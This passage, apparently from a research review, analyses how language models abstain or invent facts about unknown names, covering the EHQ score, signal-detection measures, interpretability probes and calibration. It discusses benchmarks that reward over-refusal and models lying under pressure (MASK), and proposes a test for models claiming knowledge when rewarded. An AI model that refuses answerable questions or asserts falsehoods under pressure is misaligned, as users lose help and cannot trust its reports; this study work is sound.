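Excluding calibration, a model scores 0.75 for abstaining, 0.45 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model therefore scores less for correctly stating an obscure fact, even one it is certain of, than for declining to answer. A hedged answer also scores 0.75, true or false, so GPT-5.6 Sol's "tentative" opinions about the cricket passage in *Doctor Fry* might have counted as restraint.

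A model that abstains on every question has no calibration score and therefore no EHQ, but it gets both if it answers a single question. A model that answered one obscure question correctly, with full confidence, and abstained on the other 2,999 would have an EHQ of almost exactly 1. A model that answered all 750 obscure questions correctly, with full confidence, and abstained on the rest would have an EHQ of only 0.925, even though it also makes no false claims and is far more useful.

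### Results for 14 models

The table shows half of the models:

| | Restraint | Hallucination resistance | Calibration | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
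| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The four Claude models took the top four places. Claude 5 Sonnet showed less restraint than the other three and came first because of its calibration. GPT-5.4-mini answered most of the questions, usually wrongly, but its stated confidence was the second-best predictor of which answers were right. Across the 14 models, calibration had no detectable correlation with restraint, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate one.

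The study also included four pairs of older and newer models, each from the same family. The newer model scored higher in every pair, by 0.052 on average. With only four pairs, the lowest possible p-value is .125, so the result could not have reached the usual threshold for significance. The time between a model's training cutoff and the later events also differed between models, which may have affected the comparison.

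Scores varied most on the fabricated entities, from 0.106 for the lowest scorer to 0.932 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Restraint and hallucination resistance are identical in this category, so the formula limits how often each of these two models could have abstained or hedged. The lowest scorer did so on at most 14 percent of the questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet on at least 91 percent. According to the program's labels, their false-alarm rates were therefore at least 86 percent and at most 9 percent, respectively.

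Models that did well on fabricated entities usually also did well on later events and obscure facts, with correlations of .82 to .95 between the three categories. These correlations could reflect either a general ability to notice ignorance or a difference in how readily models answer any unfamiliar question.

Scores on missing values had no detectable correlation with scores on the other three categories (correlations ranged from −.21 to .02, with wide margins of error). Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on fabricated entities and first on missing values, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on fabricated entities and eleventh on missing values. Şenol and colleagues suggest that noticing a gap in a document may be a different skill from noticing a gap in one's own knowledge. They advise anyone building a system that answers from retrieved documents to test directly whether it notices gaps in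 those documents.

The scoring makes this suggestion harder to assess. A model that gives one false answer about the 750 missing values with full confidence scores 0.749 in that category, while a model that gives 50 false answers with 50 percent confidence scores 0.825. Nova Pro's winning score was 0.764. The ranking of the better models may therefore depend more on the confidence they stated in a few false answers than on how often they invented a value.

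### The same document with the value restored

Şenol and colleagues checked whether low scores came from poor reading by putting the missing value back into 259 of the documents and asking the questions again. The models answered 99.2 percent correctly, and none made more than five errors. GPT-5.4-mini made no errors, although it ranked twelfth on EHQ. Inability to find a fact in a short document therefore does not explain the differences in EHQ. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that scores on a harder test of ability might be related to EHQ.

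The restored documents also provide what most of the dataset lacks, which is a real item to match each missing one. Counting an answer as a claim to know the value gives four outcomes:

| | The model answers | The model does not answer, or gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Value restored | 99.2% (hits) | 0.8% |

| | The model answers without qualification | The model abstains or hedges |
|---|---|---|
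| Value missing | 3.4% (false alarms) | 96.6% |

Şenol and colleagues do not calculate d′ or c, but their rates, which pool all 14 models, give

d′ = z(0.992) − z(0.034) = 2.41 + 1.83 ≈ 4.2

c = −½ [z(0.992) + z(0.034)] = −½ (2.41 − 1.83) ≈ −0.3.

The models almost always distinguished documents that contained the answer from documents that did not. The slightly negative c means they were a little more likely to invent a missing value than to fail to report one that was there. Because the rates are pooled, these figures do not describe any particular model.

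This d′ is much higher than the 2.34 for Claude Opus 4.7 on bibliography entries, but the task is much easier. The word "REDACTED" makes the gap hard to miss, whereas nothing in an invented name marks it as invented. The 259 documents may also be easier than the rest. The average score for missing values was 0.679, so the models can have held back on at most 90.5 percent of all 750 questions, compared with 96.6 percent of the matched ones. A false-alarm rate of 9.5 percent with the same hit rate would give a d′ of about 3.7.

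Even so, these figures are good evidence that refusals were selective, because a model that refused questions about documents in general would have done badly once the values were restored.

### No real counterparts for the invented entities

Şenol and colleagues did not ask matching questions about real people, organisations and places. Their questions about fabricated entities therefore give a false-alarm rate but no hit rate, d′ or c. Claude 4 Sonnet may have recognised that the names were unfamiliar, or it may have declined questions about all but the most famous names. The questions about later events and obscure facts also lack matching questions.

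GPT-4o gave about 380 confident correct answers and 1,490 confident wrong ones, while Claude 4.5 Haiku gave about 80 and 330. Claude 4.5 Haiku's EHQ is much higher, whether it learned fewer obscure facts than GPT-4o or learned many of them and declined to state them.

*AgentAbstain* shows how much a matched control can change the interpretation. In that study, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and should stop or ask for clarification in the other, for example because the instructions conflict. The researchers then added strict instructions to check every request before acting:

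| | Correctly acted, before → after | Correctly abstained, before → after | d′, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% → 84.7% | 44.0% → 75.1% | 1.49 → 1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1% → 56.4% | 79.0% → 92.9% | 1.73 → 1.77 |

A test with only tasks that call for abstention would show a clear improvement for both models. Including both halves of each pair shows that Gemini got better at telling the tasks apart, while Opus mostly became more reluctant to act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* describes a training method that made four models readier to act without significantly changing their sensitivity. If a developer used a similar method to make a model more reluctant to answer, its restraint score would rise even if the model got no better at recognising invented names.

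Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that refusing every question would maximise both restraint and hallucination resistance, and they recommend using EHQ alongside a test of answerable questions. They also call for matched questions about real entities, events before the cutoff and common facts. Such questions are feasible, since UnknownBench already pairs invented concepts with real ones. *Stick to What You Know (2026)* used that benchmark with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

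### Checking the labels against human coders

All of these results depend on the program's labels. To check those labels, two people independently labelled 560 responses, ten from each model in each category, without knowing which model had written each response. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

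| | All four labels | Restraint or unqualified answer |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | .913 | .940 |
| The program and the final human labels | .414 | .667 |

The people who labelled the responses applied the definitions consistently, so the low agreement with the program is mostly due to the program's errors. It was particularly bad at recognising hedges. It often classified responses that people considered abstentions or hedges as unqualified answers, which lowered the average restraint score by 0.139 and hallucination resistance by 0.148. It also included 23 percent of the responses that people had labelled as restraint in the calibration score, which was supposed to exclude them.

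The final human labels were not entirely independent of AI, because the corresponding author used an AI system to help resolve the 25 responses on which the two people disagreed. Those responses are less than 5 percent of the sample, so they cannot explain much of the program's disagreement with the human labels.

On average, the program understated the restraint score by about 0.06 for the Claude models and 0.17 for the others, a difference of 0.116 (p = .021). If it made the same error in hallucination resistance, that would account for about 0.09 of the Claude models' lead in EHQ. The lowest-scoring Claude model was 0.19 ahead of DeepSeek V4, which came fifth, so the lead would probably shrink but not disappear.

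Şenol and colleagues reply that they fixed the program's rules before collecting any responses, and that none refers to a particular model. They looked for the family difference only after seeing the data, and they do not claim to know its cause. When they recalculated EHQ from the human labels, the same four Claude models remained the top four, though in a different order, and no model moved by more than three places. They conclude that EHQ is better suited to rough comparisons than to measuring exact levels. This is fair, although the recalculation used only 40 responses per model.

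They reply similarly to concerns about the formula. Removing either restraint or hallucination resistance moves no model by more than two places, and giving restraint and calibration equal weight moves none by more than four, so the ranking does not depend heavily on the exact weights. But every version still rewards a model for being too cautious and declining to answer questions it could have answered.

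### Does the score measure honesty?

Şenol and colleagues define epistemic honesty as asserting what one has good reason to assert, qualifying what is uncertain and withholding what one does not know. EHQ fits the last two parts of this definition better than the first, because a justified, correct answer scores lower than an abstention.

An older measure treats the two kinds of error more evenly. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) averages a model's rate of admitting ignorance on questions it cannot answer with its rate of not refusing questions it could answer before honesty training. A model that never admits ignorance scores 50 percent, and so does one that refuses everything. This matches the paper's definition of an honest model as one that candidly answers what it knows and admits what it does not.

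Honesty in the everyday sense also depends on what the speaker believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement made to convince someone else of something the speaker believes is false. To test for lying, they pressure a model to make a false statement, for example by asking it to write a misleading press release, and then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They treat the neutral answers as the model's belief if they are consistent; otherwise they record that the model has no belief and do not count its statement as a lie.

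Their results show why honesty and accuracy need separate measures. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of .87) but to be less honest under pressure (−.60).

EHQ does not check whether a model believes the entities it describes exist. A model that confidently describes a fabricated institute may have mistaken the name for a real one, or it may be going along with a question that seems to presuppose the institute exists. The same model might deny that the institute exists if asked directly, as GPT-OSS 20B often did with PhantomBench's invented terms. Asking in a separate conversation whether each entity exists would help distinguish these cases.

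The documentation for the researchers' software, *Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ)*, states that the score does not establish "honesty as moral intent". Since correct answers also score lower than abstentions, "epistemic restraint" would be a more accurate name. Only the matched documents show that models abstained when they lacked the answer and answered when they had it, and the results for the restored documents do not count towards the score.

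## Whether a model can tell internally that a name is unknown

When a model claims to know an invented name, researchers with access to its internal activity can check whether it processed the name differently from a familiar one. They have found a clear difference in several small models, even though these models often made up facts about the name. This matters for honesty because a false claim made despite a usable signal of unfamiliarity is a different fault from one made without any signal. Neither fault alone shows that the model intended to deceive.

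### Features for known and unknown names

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which the later layers read. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers, and few of them mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns chosen from many thousands:

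activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a constant.

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a direction or a feature, and each a is that pattern's strength for the token. Most strengths are zero. Many features respond to something a person can recognise.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 complete facts about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature responded mainly to known names of all four kinds, and another mainly to unknown ones. The second responded to "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and to altered titles such as "20 Angry Men".

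The unknown names in the dataset are real, so the feature marks names the model can recall little about, whether or not they exist. This signal still suits an overclaiming test, which is about what the respondent knows.

The researchers then changed the features by adding a multiple of the chosen pattern to the activations while the chat version of the model answered questions. When they raised the unknown-name feature, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and also declined to say where LeBron James was born. Raising the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall. However, the model had previously declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, and it now stated that he was born on 1 August 1994.

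Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model a yes-or-no question about whether it was sure it knew each name, which is very close to the question on the human questionnaire. Without any intervention, the model leaned towards yes even for unknown names. It tended to claim familiarity with both known and unknown names despite having a feature that distinguished them, which looks like a threshold for claiming familiarity that is set too low.

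### Declining by default

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, recognising a name seems to switch off a default refusal. Researchers at Anthropic traced the circuit responsible in 2025. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the user asks. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress them, and the model answers that he plays basketball. The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the "known entity" features, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model apologises. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess.

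A partly familiar name can stop the model from declining a question it can't answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features. When the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model declined to answer, as it already did for a less famous researcher. The model had recognised the person, but the question was about his papers. A model that recognises a book's title and then describes a chapter it has never seen could be making the same error.

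The circuit is only part of the explanation. The researchers had to push the features far beyond their natural range, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan.

Errors about familiar subjects are also the hardest to detect from a model's internals. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) collected 8,787 wrong completions from Llama 3 8B. They blocked information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they attributed the error to something the model associated with the subject, such as the answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name. About 16 percent of the errors were of this kind. The table shows how well three signals separated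 each kind of error from correct answers, measured by AUC (0.5 is guessing).

| Signal | Errors with little link to the name | Errors from a familiar association |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Researchers can therefore probably detect a false claim about a wholly unfamiliar name from the model's internal state, but a false claim about a half-known subject may look much like real recall. The difference also affects training. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse questions on which it had made the first kind of error. It then refused 82 percent of new cases of that kind, but only 28 percent of those caused by association. It also refused 29.5 percent of questions it had previously answered correctly, so part of the change was added caution.

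### Fifty invented names and fifty real ones

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real ones. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, separated the two sets perfectly from the fifth layer onwards when judging questions left out of its training. Yet the model made up answers to about 70 percent of questions about invented items in a related set.

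To test whether the signal could control the answer, the researchers took the average difference between activations for invented and real items and added it as the model answered. The model then refused less often. They also built a detection direction from words that often open cautious answers, such as "Unfortunately". This direction worked better, reducing invented answers from about 70 to 40 percent, but a refusal direction built from words such as "cannot" had a larger effect.

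The two word-based directions were about 83 degrees apart, which is close to a right angle. Moving along one of two perpendicular directions doesn't change the position along the other, so a strong sign that Norlandia is unfamiliar can do almost nothing to make a refusal more likely. The model chooses its next word by comparing its activations with a direction for each word. When it had nearly finished processing the Norlandia question, the best match was "Nor", the start of the name. The part of the activations unrelated to detection was typically about 12 times as large as the detection part.

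The angle between the directions is weaker evidence than the interventions. Llama 3.2 1B had almost the same angle, about 78 degrees, and refused every invented item. Both word lists also favour "I" over "The", which may account for some of the small overlap between the directions. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle doesn't predict how easily a behaviour can be steered.

Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal helped. On 60 harder invented items, including the "Treaty of Valmora", refusals rose from 16 to 40. On 55 real items, they rose from none to one. If any response other than a refusal counts as a claim to know, the log-linear correction gives these values:

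| | Real items claimed (of 55) | Invented items claimed (of 60) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 55 | 44 | 1.76 | −1.49 |
| After | 54 | 20 | 2.35 | −0.75 |

The model clearly became more cautious. The rise in d′ is less certain, because the model claimed to know nearly all the real items both times, and a few more refusals on those items would have cancelled the gain.

### Does the model use the signal?

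A very large change to a feature may alter an answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the features from Ferrando and colleagues' study. They reproduced the original effect, with steering on the unknown-name feature raising abstentions from 33 to 79 percent on 400 questions. But when they changed the feature only at the name, setting it to a high value within its natural range, abstentions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it far outside that range at the same place raised abstentions by 12 points.

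They also tried copying a feature's value from one question to another. Some things have both a common name and a rare one, as with the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also called "BFP4F". The model answered 11.2 points more accurately when questions used the common name. Copying all the activations at the name from the common version to the rare one recovered nearly the whole gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it. The activations at the name therefore contained the information, but the feature that researchers had labelled "known" carried too little of it to improve accuracy.

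Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between all the activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving a known name the value of an unknown one produced 89 percent of the usual difference in abstentions, so a signal of natural size was nearly enough to make this model abstain. Giving an unknown name the value of a known one removed only 7 percent of the difference, perhaps because other parts of the model held the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, the first change produced 27 percent of the difference and the second removed 61 percent. The failure of control in Gemma therefore does not apply to all language models, and a single edit can easily miss a signal that exists in several places.

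### Specific answers about unfamiliar people

A model that doesn't recognise a name can say something vaguer but true instead of inventing an answer or refusing. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, take the idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers try to be informative but assert only what they have grounds for. Someone unsure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born could say Australia instead of Victoria.

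The researchers tested Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. They replaced real names with invented ones of a similar background, so an Australian cyclist got another Australian-sounding name. They searched the training text for a sample of both. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times and the median invented name zero to two times. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a probe on the activations at the end of the name separated real from invented names with an AUC above 0.9.

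A second probe could predict whether the model was about to give a specific or general answer. But the two signals were not coordinated, since the models overwhelmingly gave specific answers about both invented and real people. The larger models also assigned higher probability to a false specific answer than to a true general one such as "his hometown", although the smallest models did the opposite.

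These results are better evidence about the signal than about honesty. The Pythia models continue text and have had no training as assistants. In ordinary writing, a place usually follows "was born in", even when the person is obscure, so a specific place is a sensible prediction. That prediction becomes a false claim of knowledge only when a model is supposed to be answering a user.

Unfamiliar material can also change which statements a model accepts about familiar subjects. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* reports a test of 21 open models, which judged true statements before and after seeing 100 untrue ones. Some of the untrue statements came from fiction, such as one about the location of Bikini Bottom, the city in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and others used newly invented names, such as a city called Norminsk. After reading fictional statements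 about cities, the typical model stopped accepting 27 percent of the true city statements it had previously accepted, compared with just over half after reading statements about newly invented cities.

The invented names matched the letter patterns of either real or fictional ones, so unusual spelling is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Familiarity evidently affects how models treat a statement, but the test doesn't show that they recognised Norminsk as invented. They might have responded to the strange context by answering "neither true nor false" more often. Probes changed much less, by under 8 percent in every subject. But the researchers tested them by relabelling the probes' training examples, not by giving the models the same context, so this smaller change doesn't show that the models kept their original beliefs internally while answering differently.

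### Spelling and rarity

A probe that separates real from invented names may be detecting that a name like "Norlandia" is made of unusual pieces, rather than whether the model knows the name. In Galeone and colleagues' study, Gemma's input embeddings for the tokens of a name, before any layer had processed them, were enough to sort invented from real items with 83 percent accuracy. Much of the perfect score could therefore reflect the names themselves.

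Spelling can't easily explain all the results, though. The invented names in the Pythia study resembled the real ones. Ferrando and colleagues found that their unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and song titles mostly use ordinary words. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that English and Arabic share features for recognising names, although they use different scripts. The shared features are modest support, since famous names are common in both languages.

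Rarity is harder to rule out as an explanation. In Cheang and colleagues' test, Wikipedia page views alone reached an AUC of 0.87. Galeone and colleagues could also separate obscure real names from common ones almost perfectly, so the signal they found varies with how obscure a name is and is not specific to names that don't exist.

A signal of rarity may be enough for a model to answer honestly, even if it can't show that a name is invented. A person who has never heard of "plates of parallax" can truthfully say so without knowing whether it exists. Similarly, if a model's activations show that it has rarely or never encountered a name, that is good evidence for denying knowledge of it. A probe can't establish whether the model can use this evidence, because the researchers trained the probe and the model may have no equivalent. The copying experiment in Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence that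 a model can, because a natural change in the signal changed the answer.

Most of these experiments used models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, which are far smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026. Results can change with size even within a model family. Gemma 2 9B had nearly the same angle between its detection and refusal directions as Gemma 2 2B, but resisted the steering that worked on the smaller model.

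Evidence suggests that the signal persists in somewhat larger models. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* describes a signal in Gemma 3 27B that appears just after the model answers a trivia question. Among wrong answers, this signal predicted which ones the model would later flag as wrong (AUC 0.958) better than the model's stated confidence and other visible signs did (AUC 0.715). But the model still endorsed 68 percent of its wrong answers and 98 percent of its right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34. The model was judging answers rather than names, but the results show the same combination of useful internal information and a strong tendency to say yes.

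When only the developer can inspect a model, its behaviour can provide further evidence. GPT-OSS 20B probably had some sign that PhantomBench's invented terms were unfamiliar, because it rejected most of them, though it still defined many. Only a comparison with matched real terms could rule out a habit of saying no.

### Mistaken and dishonest claims

By Ren and colleagues' definition, a liar must believe that the statement is false, and a signal of unfamiliarity falls short of such a belief. Most unfamiliar names in a model's training text belong to real people and things, so a model could register that a name is new and still treat it as real. To classify a false claim, a tester needs to compare the signal with the model's answers in separate conversations:

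| Internal signal of unfamiliarity | Pattern of answers | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| None that researchers can find | Claims the name however the question is worded | Mistaken, as far as anyone can tell |
| Clear | Claims the name even in a neutral existence question | Mistaken, with relevant information unused |
| Clear | Denies knowing the name in a neutral question, but describes it when the question presupposes it | Goes along with the question; the motive, if any, is unclear |
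| Clear | Denies knowing the name in a neutral question, but claims it when the claim would earn a reward | Evidence of dishonesty |

Gemma 2 comes closest to the second pattern, because it leaned towards claiming familiarity with unknown names even when asked directly. A developer could reasonably call that a failure of honesty training, since the model had information that should have led to a different answer. But calling the model a liar requires evidence that it represented its answer as false and gave it for that reason.

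The last pattern resembles the job applicants who claimed more foils when doing so could help them get the job. None of these studies of internal signals tested for it. A tester could offer a model a higher score for appearing well read and check whether it claims to know names that it consistently denies knowing when nothing depends on the answer. If the reward changed the claims but not the internal signal of unfamiliarity, ignorance would be a poor explanation. The tester would still have to rule out that the model was role-playing in response to the offer.

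## The same answers scored by calibration, hallucination rate and signal detection

Most tests of what language models know report accuracy, calibration or a hallucination rate, not d′ and c. Two models can score the same on any one of these common measures but differ in how well they tell real items from foils, or in how readily they claim knowledge. The hypothetical models A, B and C, tested on 100 real titles and 100 foils, show which difference each measure misses.

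### Scores for stated confidence

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A well-calibrated model gets about 70 percent of its answers right when it states 70 percent confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps:

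expected calibration error = Σ (share of all answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 48 right, and gives 40 answers with 50 percent confidence and gets 20 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

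Cacioli objects that a model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets half the questions right and states 50 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to trust.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower scores are better. Unlike the calibration error, the Brier score improves when a model is more confident about its right answers than its wrong ones. But it is a single number, so it doesn't show whether a poor score comes from low sensitivity or a badly placed threshold.

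AUROC is another name for the AUC that Agrawal and colleagues used for invented references. Applied to confidence, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all would not change it.

Researchers can also ask for a model's confidence before it answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict the probability that they knew the answer to a question. Cacioli credits that paper with establishing that models can distinguish the questions they answer correctly from those they don't. The prediction resembles a familiarity rating but applies to a single question, so a model that knows *Middlemarch* well could still give a low probability for a question about a minor character.

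### Rescoring models A, B and C

In the test of 200 titles, an answer is right if the model claims to know a real title or denies knowing a foil. Suppose each model always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, so A and B always state 80 percent and C always states 70 percent.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
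| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Hallucination rate on foils | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| False claims as a share of all claims | 25% | 12.5% | 30% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.05 |
| c | −0.38 | +0.38 | 0 |

All three models have the same calibration error, although they differ in both sensitivity and criterion. Accuracy and the Brier score distinguish only C from the other two models, and the hallucination rate distinguishes only B.

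The AUROC of stated confidence is 0.5 for all three models, because each model's confidence never varies. If they rated their familiarity with each title on a fine scale, the AUROC for telling real titles from foils would be about 0.90 for A and B and 0.77 for C. This AUROC would give the same information as d′, and it would not show that B is more cautious than A.

The share of familiarity claims that are false comes closest to what a user experiences. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent measure for factual questions, called selective risk. The paper reports it with coverage, the share of questions a model answers, because a model can keep its risk low by answering very few questions. If a claim of familiarity counts as an answer, coverage is 60 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 50 percent for C.

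Selective risk and coverage together separate all three models, but both depend on how many foils the tester includes. With 10 foils instead of 100, A would make about 3 false claims and 90 true ones, and its selective risk would fall from 25 percent to about 3 percent. Its d′ and c would stay the same, because they depend only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which are calculated separately for real sources and foils.

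Signal detection ignores the content of a false claim and the harm it could do. Wrongly claiming to have heard of *The Lanternist of Ghent* counts as one false alarm, and so does claiming to know an invented medicine and recommending a dose. A criterion of zero also isn't right for every purpose. A bookseller might want a model that suggests possible matches for a half-remembered title, while a pharmacist would want one that says no unless it is nearly certain.

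### Three small models and 168,000 answers

To see whether calibration hides such differences in practice, Cacioli tested Mistral 7B Instruct and two versions of Llama 3 8B, one with instruction tuning and one without. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 answers. He measured confidence as the average log-probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer.

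The study counts a right answer as a hit if its log-probability is above a chosen cutoff, and a wrong answer above the same cutoff as a false alarm. The results therefore show how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. None of the questions was about an invented item, so a model could do well here and still claim to know every one in an overclaiming test.

The table compares the two instruction-trained models on trivia questions at a temperature of 1. The last row comes from a separate test in which the models chose among four answers.

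| | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.089 | 0.112 |
| Fitted sensitivity | 1.39 | 1.97 |
| Criterion | −2.40 | −2.69 |
| AUROC | 0.773 | 0.713 |
| Correct with four options | 97.5% | 94.5% |

Llama has the lower calibration error, but Mistral has the higher fitted sensitivity. Cacioli concludes that Mistral is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones but has a more liberal criterion, so a developer should adjust Mistral's threshold rather than try to improve its abilities.

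His other results make that conclusion doubtful. Llama has the higher AUROC, a measure that doesn't assume bell curves. If the fitted curves described Mistral's answers well, a sensitivity of 1.97 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.92, far above the 0.713 he observed. Mistral's sensitivity also fell to between 1.45 and 1.59 when he used bins with equal numbers of answers, and he considers those estimates more reliable. The imaginary models prove that calibration error can hide a difference in sensitivity, but Llama and Mistral are a weak real example of this.

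The criterion values also can't be read like those in an overclaiming test, because the models answered nearly every question and Cacioli set the cutoffs himself by dividing the range of log-probabilities into 20 bins. A value of −2.40 therefore doesn't measure how readily Llama would claim to know something if it could say no.

Log-probability also partly measures how natural an answer's wording is. When Cacioli compared the models' own wrong answers with correct answers from the answer key, sensitivity was about zero in most conditions. When he replaced those wrong answers with randomly chosen ones, sensitivity rose to between 1.7 and 3.4. The models had some information about which answers were true, but they also gave high probability to their own mistakes because these were in words they were likely to produce. For the same reason, a model's log-probability could be a poor guide to whether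 a reference it wrote is real.

### When the two curves differ in width

The simple formulas for d′ and c assume that familiarity varies equally among real items and foils. To test the equivalent assumption for right and wrong answers, Cacioli calculated z(hit rate) and z(false-alarm rate) at many cutoffs and plotted the first against the second. Equal variation gives a straight line with a slope of 1. A lower slope means that confidence varies more among right answers than wrong ones.

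The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. On trivia at a temperature of 1, it was 0.57 for Mistral, 0.63 for the instruction-trained Llama and 0.78 for the other Llama. In studies of human recognition memory, it is typically about 0.80. Cacioli's explanation is that a model has learned some correct answers very well and others only barely, while its wrong answers cluster at middling levels of confidence.

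Book titles might well behave similarly, because real ones range from *Middlemarch* to novels that hardly anyone has read, while every foil is new. If so, d′ would depend partly on the threshold. A measure called d_a corrects for this, using the slope s:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)].

When s is 1, d_a equals d′. In the formula in Cacioli's paper, s multiplies the hit-rate term instead. This is probably a misprint, because the threshold would then not cancel out.

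If the slope were 0.6, the three imaginary models would no longer line up as before:

| | d′ (assumes a slope of 1) | d_a (slope of 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.81 | 1.94 |
| Model B | 1.81 | 1.57 |
| Model C | 1.05 | 1.02 |

A would now be better than B at telling real titles from foils, and B would look as good only because it was more cautious. At this slope, raising the threshold by one standard deviation of the foil curve adds 0.4 to d′ even if the model's ability to distinguish the items hasn't changed.

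A yes-or-no test can't measure the slope, so every d′ calculated from a single pair of rates has this weakness, including the 2.34 for Claude Opus 4.7 on bibliography entries. Accounting for the slope probably wouldn't eliminate the large gap between Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2 in that test, but it could eliminate a small gap between a model that rarely says yes and one that often does.

In Cacioli's study, temperature changed both sensitivity and the criterion. Temperature can also change a model's answer, whereas changing the rewards in a human experiment leaves the items the same. As temperature increased from 0.1 to 2, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, while the trivia accuracy of the Llama model without instruction training fell from 59.2 to 33.6 percent. Cacioli attributes the rise in AUROC to a wider spread of log-probabilities, not to better knowledge. In an overclaiming test, the titles stay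 the same at every temperature, but the tester should still use the same temperature for all models.

### Better judgement or a different threshold

*AgentAbstain* is a benchmark that pairs tasks an agent should carry out with tasks it should not. Liu and colleagues calculated d′ and c for 17 models to test whether they all recognise problems equally well and differ only in their eagerness to act. The d′ values ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the margins of error for those two models did not overlap, so eagerness can't be the only difference between the models.

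Their labels are the reverse of those in an overclaiming test. They count abstaining as the yes response, so a hit is a correct abstention and a positive c means a tendency to act. The table uses action as the yes response, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative c means a tendency to act.

| | Correctly acted | Correctly abstained | Both tasks in a pair correct | d′ | c |
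|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 67.8% | 48.7% | 1.37 | −0.13 |
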